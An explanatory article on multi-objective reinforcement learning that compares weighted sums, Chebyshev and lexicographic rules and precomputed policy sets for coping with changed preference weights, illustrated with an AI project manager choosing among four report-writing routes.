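# Weighted sums and policy sets in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and what happens when preferences change

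## Objectives, rewards and weights in sequential decisions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical signal called the reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with tasks that have several conflicting objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. Its operators want to generate power, supply water to farmers downstream and prevent floods, but storing more water for the farmers raises the risk of a flood.

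Researchers handle such conflicts in two main ways. They can train the agent on a weighted sum of the objectives, or they can compute a set of policies (rules of behaviour) that offer different trade-offs and choose among them later. Either way, someone must eventually state how much each objective counts, and people change their minds. Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, a paper on AI systems that manage projects, that both approaches "break when preference weights shift online", meaning while the system is running. Yet Hayes and colleagues had earlier listed the ability to cope with changed preferences as a reason to use multi-objective methods, and they trace the problem to work by Natarajan and Tadepalli in 2005. Deciding between these positions requires some precise definitions.

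### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a sequential decision is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in discrete time steps in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, and it requires the description of the state to include everything about the past that affects the future.

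For an AI manager running a report project, the state would cover which tasks are finished, what the workers have written so far and which of them are free. The manager's actions would include assigning a task, splitting one into smaller tasks and checking a draft. A policy maps each state to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each action. It covers every state the manager might meet, so it is closer to a complete way of running the project than to a fixed schedule.

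The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole course of events, even where that means giving up some reward now. The total from a given moment onward is the return. If the task ends, as a report does, the return can be a plain sum. If the task goes on indefinitely, a plain sum may be infinite, and the usual remedy is discounting: the designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies each reward by γ once more for every further step of delay,

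G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, later rewards count for more.

Most tasks involve chance, so one policy can produce many different returns. The value of a policy is its average, or expected, return. Most learning algorithms rely on a recursive property of values, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. An agent can use this to improve its estimate for one state from its estimates for the states that follow, without waiting for the end of the task. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, stress that the equation relies on returns being sums. Some ways of combining objectives destroy this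 additivity.

### A reward for each objective

A single reward can combine several objectives, as in Sutton and Barto's example of a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The designer has therefore fixed an exchange rate of three cans to one rescue. If the office staff later decide that rescues are worse than that, they can't recalculate the old totals at a new rate, because the rewards don't record cans and rescues separately.

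Sutton and others hold that this format is enough. Their "reward hypothesis" states that one can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Roijers and colleagues take this to allow for problems with several objectives, but to imply that one can always convert them into ordinary problems with a single reward. Their survey is largely about the cases where this conversion is impossible, impractical or unwise.

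The multi-objective Markov decision process postpones the conversion. Hayes and colleagues define it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, **R**⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the probability of each next state, γ is the discount factor, μ is the distribution over starting states, and **R** is the reward function. Everything is as before except **R**, which returns a vector of d numbers for each transition, one per objective, where d is at least 2. For instance, when the AI manager pays for a second reviewer, the entry for cost goes down, the entry for speed probably does too, and the entry for quality goes up.

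Adding up vectors entry by entry gives a vector, so the value of a policy π is now a value vector:

**V**(π) = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …]

A policy's value vector lists the expected total reward for each objective. By convention, higher is better for every objective, so a designer who wants low cost records cost as a negative number or as a saving.

Supporting several objectives requires only a small change in software. MO-Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments for multi-objective reinforcement learning, uses the same interface as the single-objective library Gymnasium, except that each step returns an array of rewards instead of one number.

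Keeping the entries apart also makes an agent's actions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has destroyed a vase and an owner who wants to know why it did not swerve. If the robot has a single reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the total by 3.451. If it keeps its objectives separate, the owner can learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then judge whether the robot misestimated the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much importance, and only the second error concerns preferences.

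Value vectors lose information, though. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) modifies Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. The modified version has treasures on the left and right of the map, so policies with neighbouring value vectors can send the submarine in opposite directions. If the water on the right were dangerous and danger were not an objective, the vectors would not reflect the danger.

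### Why value vectors order policies only partially

With a single reward and a given starting point, either one of two policies has a higher value or their values are equal. This total order gives the phrase "the best policy" its meaning. Vectors of values, with one entry per objective, have no such natural order. One policy may do better than another on cost but worse on quality, and arithmetic alone cannot determine which is better overall.

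A policy Pareto-dominates another if its value vector is at least as high in every objective and strictly higher in at least one. A policy worth (0.7, 0.6) dominates one worth (0.7, 0.4), and nobody who wants more of both objectives would choose the second. Neither (0.7, 0.4) nor (0.5, 0.6) dominates the other. Dominance therefore gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of policies but not others. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front.

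Dominance can rule out policies without any knowledge of what the user prefers, beyond the assumption that more is better. Choosing among the policies on the front requires additional information about how to prioritise the objectives, as Roijers and colleagues put it.

If the client sets a hard limit on cost and will reject any report that exceeds it, a policy that breaks the limit is worse than every policy that respects it, however good its report. Roijers and colleagues therefore distinguish such constraints from objectives. A constraint takes priority over all the objectives, which can be traded off against one another.

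### Utility functions and weight vectors

A utility function u turns a policy's value vector into one number, so once u is fixed, any two policies can be compared. Usually u must at least be increasing, meaning that a policy's utility rises if it gains in some objective and loses in none. A dominated policy can then never be the best choice.

The simplest utility function is the weighted sum,

u(**V**) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_dV_d

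in which the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Together they form the weight vector **w**. A weight states how much one unit of an objective contributes to the total, and the phrase "one unit" matters. Roijers and colleagues illustrate it with a mine that yields several minerals. The value vector lists the expected kilos of each, the weights are the day's prices per kilo, rescaled to sum to 1, and the weighted sum is the worth of everything the mine produces, up to that rescaling. If the operator started counting one mineral in tonnes, its weight relative to the others would have to grow a thousandfold for the same preferences. A weight of 0.6 thus does not mean "60% important" in any absolute sense. It is one side of an exchange rate between particular units.

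The requirement that weights sum to 1 is only a convention. The sample code for MO-Gymnasium uses weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 1.2, and dividing each by 1.2 would leave the ranking of all policies unchanged. The convention makes the possible weights easier to picture. With three objectives, the weight vectors fill a triangle in which each corner represents a user who cares about only one objective, and the centre represents a user who gives all three equal weight. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses such a triangle for trucks that balance safety, time and energy, and *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) uses weight vectors of the same form to steer humanoid robots.

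Weighted sums cannot express every preference, but most of the field uses them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) calls linear preference "ubiquitous" because the algorithms are straightforward and the weights are easy to interpret.

### Four routes to one report

Masters and colleagues illustrate their AI manager with the task of writing an updated quarterly report for a client. The manager breaks the work into tasks and assigns them to human and AI workers. It answers to a stakeholder, whose preferences are expressed as weights on objectives such as cost, speed and quality. Their full model is a game among many agents, each of which sees only part of the situation. A much smaller version is enough here, in which the workers behave predictably enough to count as part of the environment and the manager knows four policies, or routes,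 for getting the report done. Route A is cheap and leaves nearly everything to inexpensive AI workers. Route B is fast and uses many workers in parallel. Route C is careful and includes repeated human review. Route D balances the other three.

The table gives each route's value vector and its weighted sum under two weight vectors. The scores are invented for illustration and range from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The weights are in the order cost saving, speed, quality.

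| Route | Cost saving | Speed | Quality | Total under (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Total under (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cheap | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | **0.72** | 0.52 |
| B, fast | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| C, careful | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.37 | **0.67** |
| D, balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

No route dominates another, so all four lie on the Pareto front. A scores highest for cost saving, B for speed and C for quality, so none of these three is dominated. D leads on no objective, but it has better quality than A and saves more money than B or C, so none of them dominates it either. Someone who knew only the value vectors could not rule out any of the four.

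Suppose the stakeholder cares most about money at first and sets the weights to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Route A then scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, well ahead of the other routes. Later the client turns out to be more demanding than expected, and the stakeholder changes the weights to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Route C now comes first with 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.67, and route A drops to last with 0.52.

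As weight moves gradually from cost to quality, with speed held at 0.2, the two weights become equal at 0.4. Beyond that point quality is the more important objective, but route A remains the best choice until the weight on quality reaches 0.48. The order of the stakeholder's priorities can therefore change without changing the best policy. At 0.48 the best choice switches directly from A to C, so a minute change in the weights lowers cost saving from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises quality from 0.4 to 0.95. Mone and colleagues warn that when designers retrain agents after adjusting the weights, small changes can produce drastically different behaviour.

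The four routes have the same costs, speed and report quality as they did before the client complained. Hayes and colleagues distinguish a change of preferences from a change in the environment, because when preferences change, the decision process stays the same and only the user's view of its outcomes changes. Masters and colleagues instead include the stakeholder's weights in the state, where they can change during the work and the manager may not fully observe them. On either description, the manager chose route A for good reasons that no longer hold, and part of the budget and time may already be gone. What should an agent do when the stakeholder moves from the first weights to the second?

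## Combining objectives into one number

When preferences change, the simplest approach is to put the new weights into the weighted sum and retrain the manager. Training on a weighted sum (linear scalarisation) needs no special algorithm, which explains much of its popularity, but it restricts which policies training can produce. How much this matters depends on whether the manager may act at random and whether the stakeholder cares about one report or the average of many.

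### Why a weighted sum leaves an ordinary problem

Suppose that somebody has fixed the weights before training starts. The manager should then maximise **w** · **V**(π), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Roijers and colleagues show in one line why standard methods can do this:

**w** · **V**(π) = **w** · E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + …] = E[**w** · **r**₁ + γ(**w** · **r**₂) + …]

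The first step writes out the definition of the value vector. The second step moves the weights inside the expectation and the sum. The weights work like a fixed exchange rate. A traveller who converts her spending into dollars at a fixed rate gets the same total whether she converts each bill separately or all of them at the end of the week. Moving the weights inside the expectation doesn't change the result either, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations.

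The right-hand side is the value of the same policy in a task with a single reward, **w** · **r**, at each step. The designer can therefore collapse every reward vector into one number as soon as it arrives and hand the result to any single-objective algorithm. The Bellman equation holds for the collapsed reward,

V_w(s) = E[**w** · **r** + γV_w(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. A classical theorem then guarantees that at least one of the best policies is deterministic and stationary. Such a policy always takes the same action in the same state, without tossing coins or remembering how it got there.

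The objectives must share one discount factor. Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari noted in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998) that when the discount factors differ, weighting the values is not the same as weighting the immediate rewards. A stakeholder who discounts future costs more steeply than future quality therefore can't weight the immediate rewards in place of the values.

### Why a weight is not an importance score

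Weights convert between the units of different objectives, so equal weights don't imply equal influence. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to call external software tools, using one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward was either 0 or 1. In a plain sum, going from the worst to the best correctness score counts six times as much as going from the worst to the best format score, although nobody chose that ratio to reflect priorities.

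The training algorithm can distort the weights further. Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and adds up each response's rewards. It then rates each response by how many standard deviations its total is above or below the group's average. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into computer programs, points out that a reward that varies a lot between responses can dominate this rating even when the designer gave other rewards substantial weight. If every response in the group gets the same score on an objective, that objective doesn't affect the comparison, whatever its weight.

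To handle differences in units, Liu and colleagues standardise each reward separately before applying the weights. They found that when one objective was much easier than another, the model often still concentrated on the easier one, and giving the harder one a large weight did not always help.

Even when training works perfectly, outcomes respond unevenly to changes in the weights. Hayes and colleagues warn that an engineer who wants to double a plant's average power output can't do it by doubling the weight on power. The same unevenness appears in the choice among the four routes. With the weight on speed held at 0.2, halving the weight on cost from 0.8 to 0.4 leaves the manager on route A, but a tiny cut near the switching point moves the manager to route C.

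In practice, engineers tend to guess some weights, train the agent, look at what it does and adjust the weights until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process". It can end with a policy far from the best one, and it leaves engineers to make trade-offs that someone else should make, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. A first study trained a controller on a single reward and got acceptable results, but a later study tried several utility functions and found better controllers.

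### Policies that no weights select

A weighted sum can miss a worthwhile policy whatever weights are chosen. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods and has three time steps left before it must recharge. It can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood, two in the second, or one in each, so the possible returns are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). If the first neighbourhood has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, these options score 3w, 2(1 − w) and 1. The balanced option scores at least as high as (3, 0) only if w is at most 1/3, and at least as high as (0, 2) only if w is at least 1/2, so no weight makes it the best option.

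Plotting each option as a point, with rides in the first neighbourhood on the horizontal axis and rides in the second on the vertical axis, shows why. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Maximising the weighted sum means sliding this line outward, without turning it, to the last point it can touch. The point (1, 1) lies in a dent between the other two, so the line always passes it before reaching the last point. With three objectives, the line becomes a plane and the same reasoning applies.

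Route D, the balanced way of producing the report, lies in such a dent. Imagine a manager who follows routes A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33. On average it achieves

0.40 × (0.9, 0.5, 0.4) + 0.27 × (0.4, 0.9, 0.5) + 0.33 × (0.2, 0.3, 0.95) ≈ (0.534, 0.542, 0.609),

which beats D's (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) on every objective. The mixture therefore has a higher weighted sum than D under any weights. Its weighted sum is also an average of the sums for A, B and C, and an average can't exceed its largest component. At least one of A, B and C must then beat D, whatever the weights.

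Under weights of about (0.29, 0.25, 0.46), D scores 0.546, only slightly below the 0.57 that A, B and C all score. A stakeholder whose preferences are a weighted sum loses nothing by ignoring D. Discarding policies like D is a problem for people with other preferences, such as the mine owner Roijers and colleagues describe. In one version of the example, the owner can dig at a site with only one mineral, a site with only another, or a poorer site with both. The owner prefers the poorer site because it gives something to clients with different interests. No prices per kilo would give that site the highest weighted sum.

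### What randomised policies change

The argument against D relied on a manager who picks a route at random. If the stakeholder permits this, the random mixture counts as a policy and dominates D. D was on the Pareto front when the four routes were the only policies, but it no longer is, so it is not a flaw that a weighted sum never selects it.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) that when policies may randomise, the attainable value vectors form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Every policy on the Pareto front then maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. When policies must be deterministic, some policies on the front may maximise no such sum. Weighted sums have this defect only in the deterministic case, though authors often describe it as general.

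A policy can be reachable in this mathematical sense even if no choice of weights reliably steers an agent to it. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). All mixtures of the two lie on the straight line between them. Equal weights give every mixture the same score, so an algorithm may return any of them, and any other weights select one of the two pure actions. A stakeholder who wants a 70:30 mixture therefore can't choose weights that select only that mixture. The mixture of A, B and C has the same problem. It is optimal only under the weights at which all three routes tie, and with those weights an algorithm could return A alone.

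Some tasks also rule out random choice. Roijers and colleagues note that choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate or even unethical. In a long task, an agent can sometimes alternate between actions instead. Their example, adapted from White (1982), has one state and three actions that yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the balanced action is worth (10, 10), while alternating between the other two is worth about (15.8, 14.2). The alternating policy is deterministic, but it requires memory because each action depends on the previous one.

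### One run or the average of many

A client who commissions a single report may not care that the mixture is better on average. About a third of the time, that client gets the slow and expensive route C. Whether the average matters depends on where the utility function enters the calculation, and there are two possibilities. Let **G** be the vector of returns from a single run:

- The scalarised expected return (SER) is u(E[**G**]). It averages the returns first and then applies the utility function.
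- The expected scalarised return (ESR) is E[u(**G**)]. It applies the utility function to each run and then averages the results.

The SER and ESR are equal for a weighted sum, by the same argument that showed the Bellman equation still holds. For other utility functions they can differ greatly. Suppose the taxi's owner wants both neighbourhoods to get service and measures utility by the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. One ride in each neighbourhood has a utility of 1. If the taxi instead spends half its days entirely in the first neighbourhood and half entirely in the second, its average return is (1.5, 1), so the SER is about 1.22. But each day one of the neighbourhoods gets no rides, so the utility is always 0 and the ESR is 0. When u is concave, meaning roughly that it favours balance and that further gains add less and less utility, the ESR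 never exceeds the SER.

Hayes and colleagues recommend ESR when people draw utility from individual outcomes, as patients do from their own treatment. SER suits cases where the average over many runs matters. Either can suit the same task. A commuter might want cost and comfort to balance out over a year, or might want each journey to be tolerable. In the AI manager example, a firm that produces hundreds of reports could reasonably use SER, while ESR better describes the client waiting for one updated quarterly report.

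### How non-linear utility breaks the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation lets an agent judge its options by their future rewards alone. With a non-linear utility function, the best choice can also depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. Peng and colleagues give an example in which utility is the product of the returns on two objectives, and the agent can choose between future returns of (1, 1) and (10, 0). If it has collected nothing so far, the utilities are 1 and 0, so it should choose (1, 1). If it has already collected (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with utilities of 11 and 100, so it should choose (10, 0). The state of the environment can be identical in both cases, so no policy that depends only on the state can choose correctly in both.

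Peng and colleagues restore the recursion by adding two items to what the agent keeps track of: the vector of rewards accrued so far, **R**, and the number of steps left, t. When no steps are left, the value is simply the utility of what the agent has collected. Before that, the value is the best expected value one step later, after the new reward has joined the total:

V(s, **R**, 0) = u(**R**)

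V(s, **R**, t) = max over actions a of E[V(s′, **R** + γᵏ**r**(s, a), t − 1)]

Here k is the number of steps already taken. The algorithm applies the utility function only at the end, to the complete total, so it never has to split utility into past and future contributions. Accrued reward becomes important again when the weights change mid-task.

Tracking accrued reward takes much more computation, because each state needs a separate value for every total the agent might have reached. Peng and colleagues limit the number of values by rounding totals down to a grid. They prove that if the utility function is smooth, a fine enough grid brings the policy as close to the optimum as desired. The grid grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, two objectives need about 10,000 grid points and five need about 10 billion.

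They tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi with two to five queues of passengers, treating each queue as an objective. With the geometric mean as utility, it scored 7.56 with two queues and 2.31 with five. A policy trained on an equally weighted sum scored 0 in both cases. Neglecting one queue in each run is enough to produce this score, because a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. When the utility function was close to an ordinary average, the difference with two queues was much smaller, at 9.63 against 7.83. The new algorithm did worse than a simple policy when utility was the lower of two queues' totals. It scored 3.00, whereas the simple policy, which served each queue for a fixed number of steps, scored 4.07. Peng and colleagues used a coarser grid than their guarantee requires, so this result doesn't contradict the proof.

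### Minimising the largest shortfall

A stakeholder who wants a report without any serious weakness can say so with Chebyshev scalarisation (many papers spell it "Tchebycheff"). It starts from an ideal point **z**, which lists an excellent score for each objective, and measures how far a policy falls short of it. The best policy is the one with the smallest value of

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ(π)).

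The rule scores each route only by its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point. With (1, 1, 1) as the ideal point and equal weights, the largest unweighted shortfalls are 0.6 for route A (on quality), 0.6 for B (on cost), 0.8 for C (on cost) and 0.5 for D. The rule selects D because its largest shortfall is the smallest, whereas no weighted sum could select D.

Qiu and colleagues set the ideal point slightly above the best attainable value of each objective. They prove that, for every policy on the Pareto front, some set of weights then selects that policy or another with the same value vector. This holds whether or not the manager may randomise. Different mixtures along a flat face also get different weights, so the stakeholder in their example could ask for a 70:30 mixture. For some weights, the rule ties a good policy with one that is worse on an objective other than the bottleneck.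 Roijers and colleagues describe a version that breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the total weighted shortfall.

A larger Chebyshev weight on an objective means that the stakeholder tolerates less of a shortfall on it. Unlike a weight in a sum, it doesn't set how much of one objective makes up for a loss in another, because making a route faster doesn't improve its score while cost is its weakest point.

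The rule isn't additive, so a designer can't apply it to each reward as it arrives and add up the scores. Roijers and colleagues give an example with an ideal point of (3, 3), where an agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0). The total equals the ideal point, so it should score 0, the best possible. Scoring the two rewards separately, with equal weights, gives −1.515 each time and −3.03 in total. Qiu and colleagues developed algorithms for this problem that work only for policies that may randomise. They leave the deterministic case open.

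Whether route D is the best choice now depends on whether the stakeholder uses SER or ESR. The mixture of A, B and C averages (0.534, 0.542, 0.609), and the largest shortfall of that average is 0.466, which is better than D's 0.5. Under SER, a manager who may randomise should therefore still reject D. However, each individual report comes from A, B or C and has a largest shortfall of 0.6, 0.6 or 0.8. If each route reliably produces the scores in its row, these shortfalls average about 0.67, and D is clearly better under ESR. D is therefore the right choice for a stakeholder who judges each report separately or doesn't want the manager to pick routes at random.

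### Strict rankings

Some people don't want to trade their objectives against each other. A lexicographic preference ranks the objectives strictly, so the most important one decides and the next matters only if there is a tie. If quality ranks above cost, no saving can make up for even a small loss of quality. When there are only finitely many policies, a weighted sum can reproduce such a ranking if the weights are far enough apart, but over a continuous range of value vectors, no function that assigns each vector a single number can represent it.

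A strict ranking uses the lower objectives only to break ties, and exact ties are rare. Among the four routes, the ranking "quality, cost, speed" selects C on quality alone. Gabor and colleagues dealt with this by capping the top objective. Their example is Leibniz's ass, which stands between two plates of food. If it eats from one, a thief may take the other, so it guards both and starves. They minimise thefts on condition that the ass eats enough to survive. Food beyond that amount doesn't count, so many policies tie on food and the number of thefts can decide between them.

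*gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) describes a common form of this idea, thresholded lexicographic ordering. The agent caps the value of every objective except the last at a threshold, then compares actions one objective at a time. In the route example, a stakeholder who considers a quality of 0.6 good enough and then wants to save money gets route D, because C and D tie on capped quality and D saves more. If the stakeholder raises the threshold to 0.61, D falls below it and the choice changes to C.

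Someone has to pick these thresholds, and like weights, they depend on the units of the objectives. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises earlier methods because users must match thresholds to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses a tolerance instead of a cap. Its algorithm optimises the first objective, keeps all actions within a small margin of the best, chooses among those by the second objective, and so on down the list. This margin also depends on the units of the objective.

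Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, show that using weights in place of a ranking can worsen results on the most important objective. They trained a language model with about 30 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems with correct answers, good reasoning and concise text, in that order of priority. With equal weights, the average response shrank from 16,300 tokens (word fragments) to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 0.711 to 0.559. When correctness was weighted 25 times as heavily as each of the other objectives, accuracy was 0.700, still slightly below the original 0.711.

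Jang and colleagues' own method uses specialist models as teachers. It checks each response against the objectives in order of priority, and the specialist for the first unsatisfied objective corrects it. The method then removes parts of the correction that conflict with higher-ranked specialists. With two specialists, accuracy rose to 0.745, and the model achieved 47% of a specialist's gain in conciseness. With four specialists and five objectives, the model kept about 90% of the gains on the top two objectives but ended slightly below its starting point on the next two. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities can leave lower-ranked objectives neglected. They repeated training only for the version with two specialists, so the exact figures for four are less certain.

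A simpler method is to withhold a low-priority reward until the response meets a threshold on a high-priority one. Liu and colleagues found that this protected the high-priority objective better than giving it a larger weight did. Once the low-priority reward, which was easier to earn, stopped dominating, the remaining weights also had more of their intended effect.

### Rankings that depend on the situation

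The right order of priorities may vary with the circumstances. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) consider a car whose objectives are short travel time, safety and avoiding uneven roads. Travel time comes first on a highway, pedestrian safety in a busy urban area, and avoiding uneven surfaces in a construction zone. Each state belongs to one of these contexts, and each context has its own ranking of the objectives.

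Their algorithm first computes a complete policy for each context, as if that context applied everywhere. It then combines the policies by using, in each state, the policy for that state's context. These policies can conflict. For example, the highway policy might send the car into the city while the urban policy sends it back to the highway, so that it circles forever. If the algorithm finds states from which the car has no chance of reaching its destination, it recomputes the policies of the lower-priority contexts while holding those of the higher-priority contexts fixed, and involves more contexts if necessary. If a policy without such conflicts exists, the algorithm will find one.

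The car's priorities change during the journey, but the designer knows in advance what all the rankings are and where each applies, so they are part of the problem that the algorithm solves. The planner doesn't have this information in advance when a stakeholder changes the ranking after the client complains.

### Re-ranking and small changes of weight

A weight shift is a change in the weights after training or execution has begun. A re-ranking is a weight shift that also changes the objectives' order of importance. Whether re-rankings are the dangerous shifts, and whether an agent can ignore small adjustments, depends on the rule for combining the objectives, as the four routes show. In the table, the stakeholder moves weight from cost to quality while the weight on speed stays at 0.2. The strict ranking puts the objective with the largest weight first and uses no thresholds.

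| Weight on cost | Weight on quality | Weighted sum | Chebyshev, ideal point (1, 1, 1) | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | A | A | A |
| 0.42 | 0.38 | A | D | A |
| 0.38 | 0.42 | A | D | C |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | C | D | C |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | C | C | C |

Quality overtakes cost between the second and third rows. Under the strict ranking, the selected policy changes only at this point, so a stakeholder with strict priorities can adjust the weights without changing the policy as long as the order at the top stays the same. The weighted sum still selects A in the third row and jumps to C in the fourth. Dornheim lists such large policy changes after small preference changes among the drawbacks of linear methods. With Chebyshev scalarisation, the manager moves from A to D when the weight on quality reaches about 0.36 and from D to C at about 0.53, so two smaller jumps replace the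 large one.

Whether a shift in preferences changes the order of the weights also depends on the objectives' units, because rescaling an objective changes its weight. The order reflects priorities only when the objectives have comparable scales. With a weighted sum, the policy needs to change when the weights cross a point where two policies tie, and finding those points requires the value vectors of the alternative policies.

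## Computing a set of policies instead of one

If a manager already has a good policy for every weight vector the stakeholder might choose, it needs no training when the weights change. It multiplies each stored value vector by the new weights and switches to the policy with the highest total. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport operator who trades commuters' time against pollution and must buy pollution credits at a changing price. Making a new plan every day may take too long. Computing a set of plans that includes a best one for every possible price takes even longer, but the operator does it only once, in advance.

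A set of policies also helps people who can't put their preferences into numbers. Suppose a new train line would speed up the system but spoil a beautiful view, and a committee whose members disagree has to decide. Roijers and colleagues point out that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing from actual alternatives. The committee can look through the set and pick a plan without agreeing on weights.

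### Fronts, hulls and coverage sets

The largest set worth considering is the Pareto front, which contains all four routes when the manager can't randomise.

The convex hull is a smaller set, containing only the policies that have the highest weighted sum under at least one weight vector. Routes A, B and C are in it, but D isn't, because for every choice of weights at least one of the other three has a higher weighted sum.

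A convex coverage set is any subset of the convex hull that contains a best policy for every weight vector. Here it must contain A, B and C, since each is the only best route under some weights, so the hull and the coverage set are the same. They can differ when a policy is best only in ties. For example, a fifth route E could have the value vector (0.55, 0.4, 0.675), exactly halfway between those of A and C. Its weighted sum would always be the average of A's and C's, so it could come first only when A and C tie for first place. E would belong to the convex hull, but a coverage set could leave it out. If the manager may randomise between routes, the hull contains infinitely many such mixtures, but A, B and C alone are still a coverage set.

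Whether a policy belongs in a coverage set can also depend on where the task starts. The four value vectors describe the routes from the beginning of the project, so a manager halfway through would need different vectors.

### The whole front, or only what users need

Many papers take the Pareto front as the solution to a multi-objective problem. Roijers and colleagues call this the axiomatic approach and reject it. In their utility-based approach, the designer works out which policies the set must contain from what is known about the users' utility functions and the kinds of policy they allow. For example, if the stakeholder will only ever use weighted sums, there is no need to train a policy for route D.

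They conclude that the whole front is necessary only when users may have non-linear utility functions and also insist on deterministic policies. With linear utility, a coverage set is enough by definition. If users accept random choices, the designer can mix policies from a coverage set to match or beat any other policy on the front, just as the mixture of A, B and C beats D.

Another drawback of the front is that it can contain a huge number of policies with almost identical values. Some researchers therefore compute an approximate front, which leaves out a policy if another one comes within a small margin of it on every objective.

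However, the one situation that requires the whole front may be common. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) observe in *Divide and Conquer* that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability. The argument from mixtures also concerns averages, so it doesn't apply to a client who judges a single report.

A coverage set for weighted sums contains an optimal policy for any new weights, but it may not contain one if the stakeholder adopts a different type of utility function. Someone who has used weighted sums so far might decide that the next report must not have any serious weakness. This is a Chebyshev preference, and it may call for route D. A manager that stored only A, B and C can't offer D under any weights.

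### Convex hull value iteration

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) illustrates the problem with a guinea pig in a maze. On each run, it can reach one of four stashes of food, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4) in hay and carrot. An animal that gives hay a weight above 0.6 should go to the first, one that gives carrot a weight above 0.6 should go to the second, and all others should go to the third. The fourth, like route D, is on the Pareto front but is never the best choice.

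Their algorithm finds all the useful policies at once. It extends value iteration, a standard method that applies the Bellman equation to every state again and again until the values stop changing. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each action in each state. Convex hull value iteration stores a set of vectors, **Q**(s, a), and updates it by the rule

**Q**(s, a) = E[**r**(s, a) + γ hull ⋃ **Q**(s′, a′)]

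where the union runs over all actions a′ in the next state s′. The update has four steps:

1. Collect the vectors stored for all actions in the next state.
2. Delete those that are best under no weights. This is the "hull" operation.
3. Multiply the remaining vectors by γ and add the immediate reward vector to each.
4. If chance determines the next state, form every combination of one vector per possible next state, average each combination using the probabilities, and delete the useless results.

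Suppose the manager must write an outline before choosing a route, and the outline reduces cost saving by 0.05. If we ignore discounting, step 1 collects the vectors for A, B, C and D, and step 2 deletes D. Step 3 gives (0.85, 0.5, 0.4), (0.35, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.15, 0.3, 0.95) as the set for "write the outline". The manager can wait to choose among them until it knows the weights.

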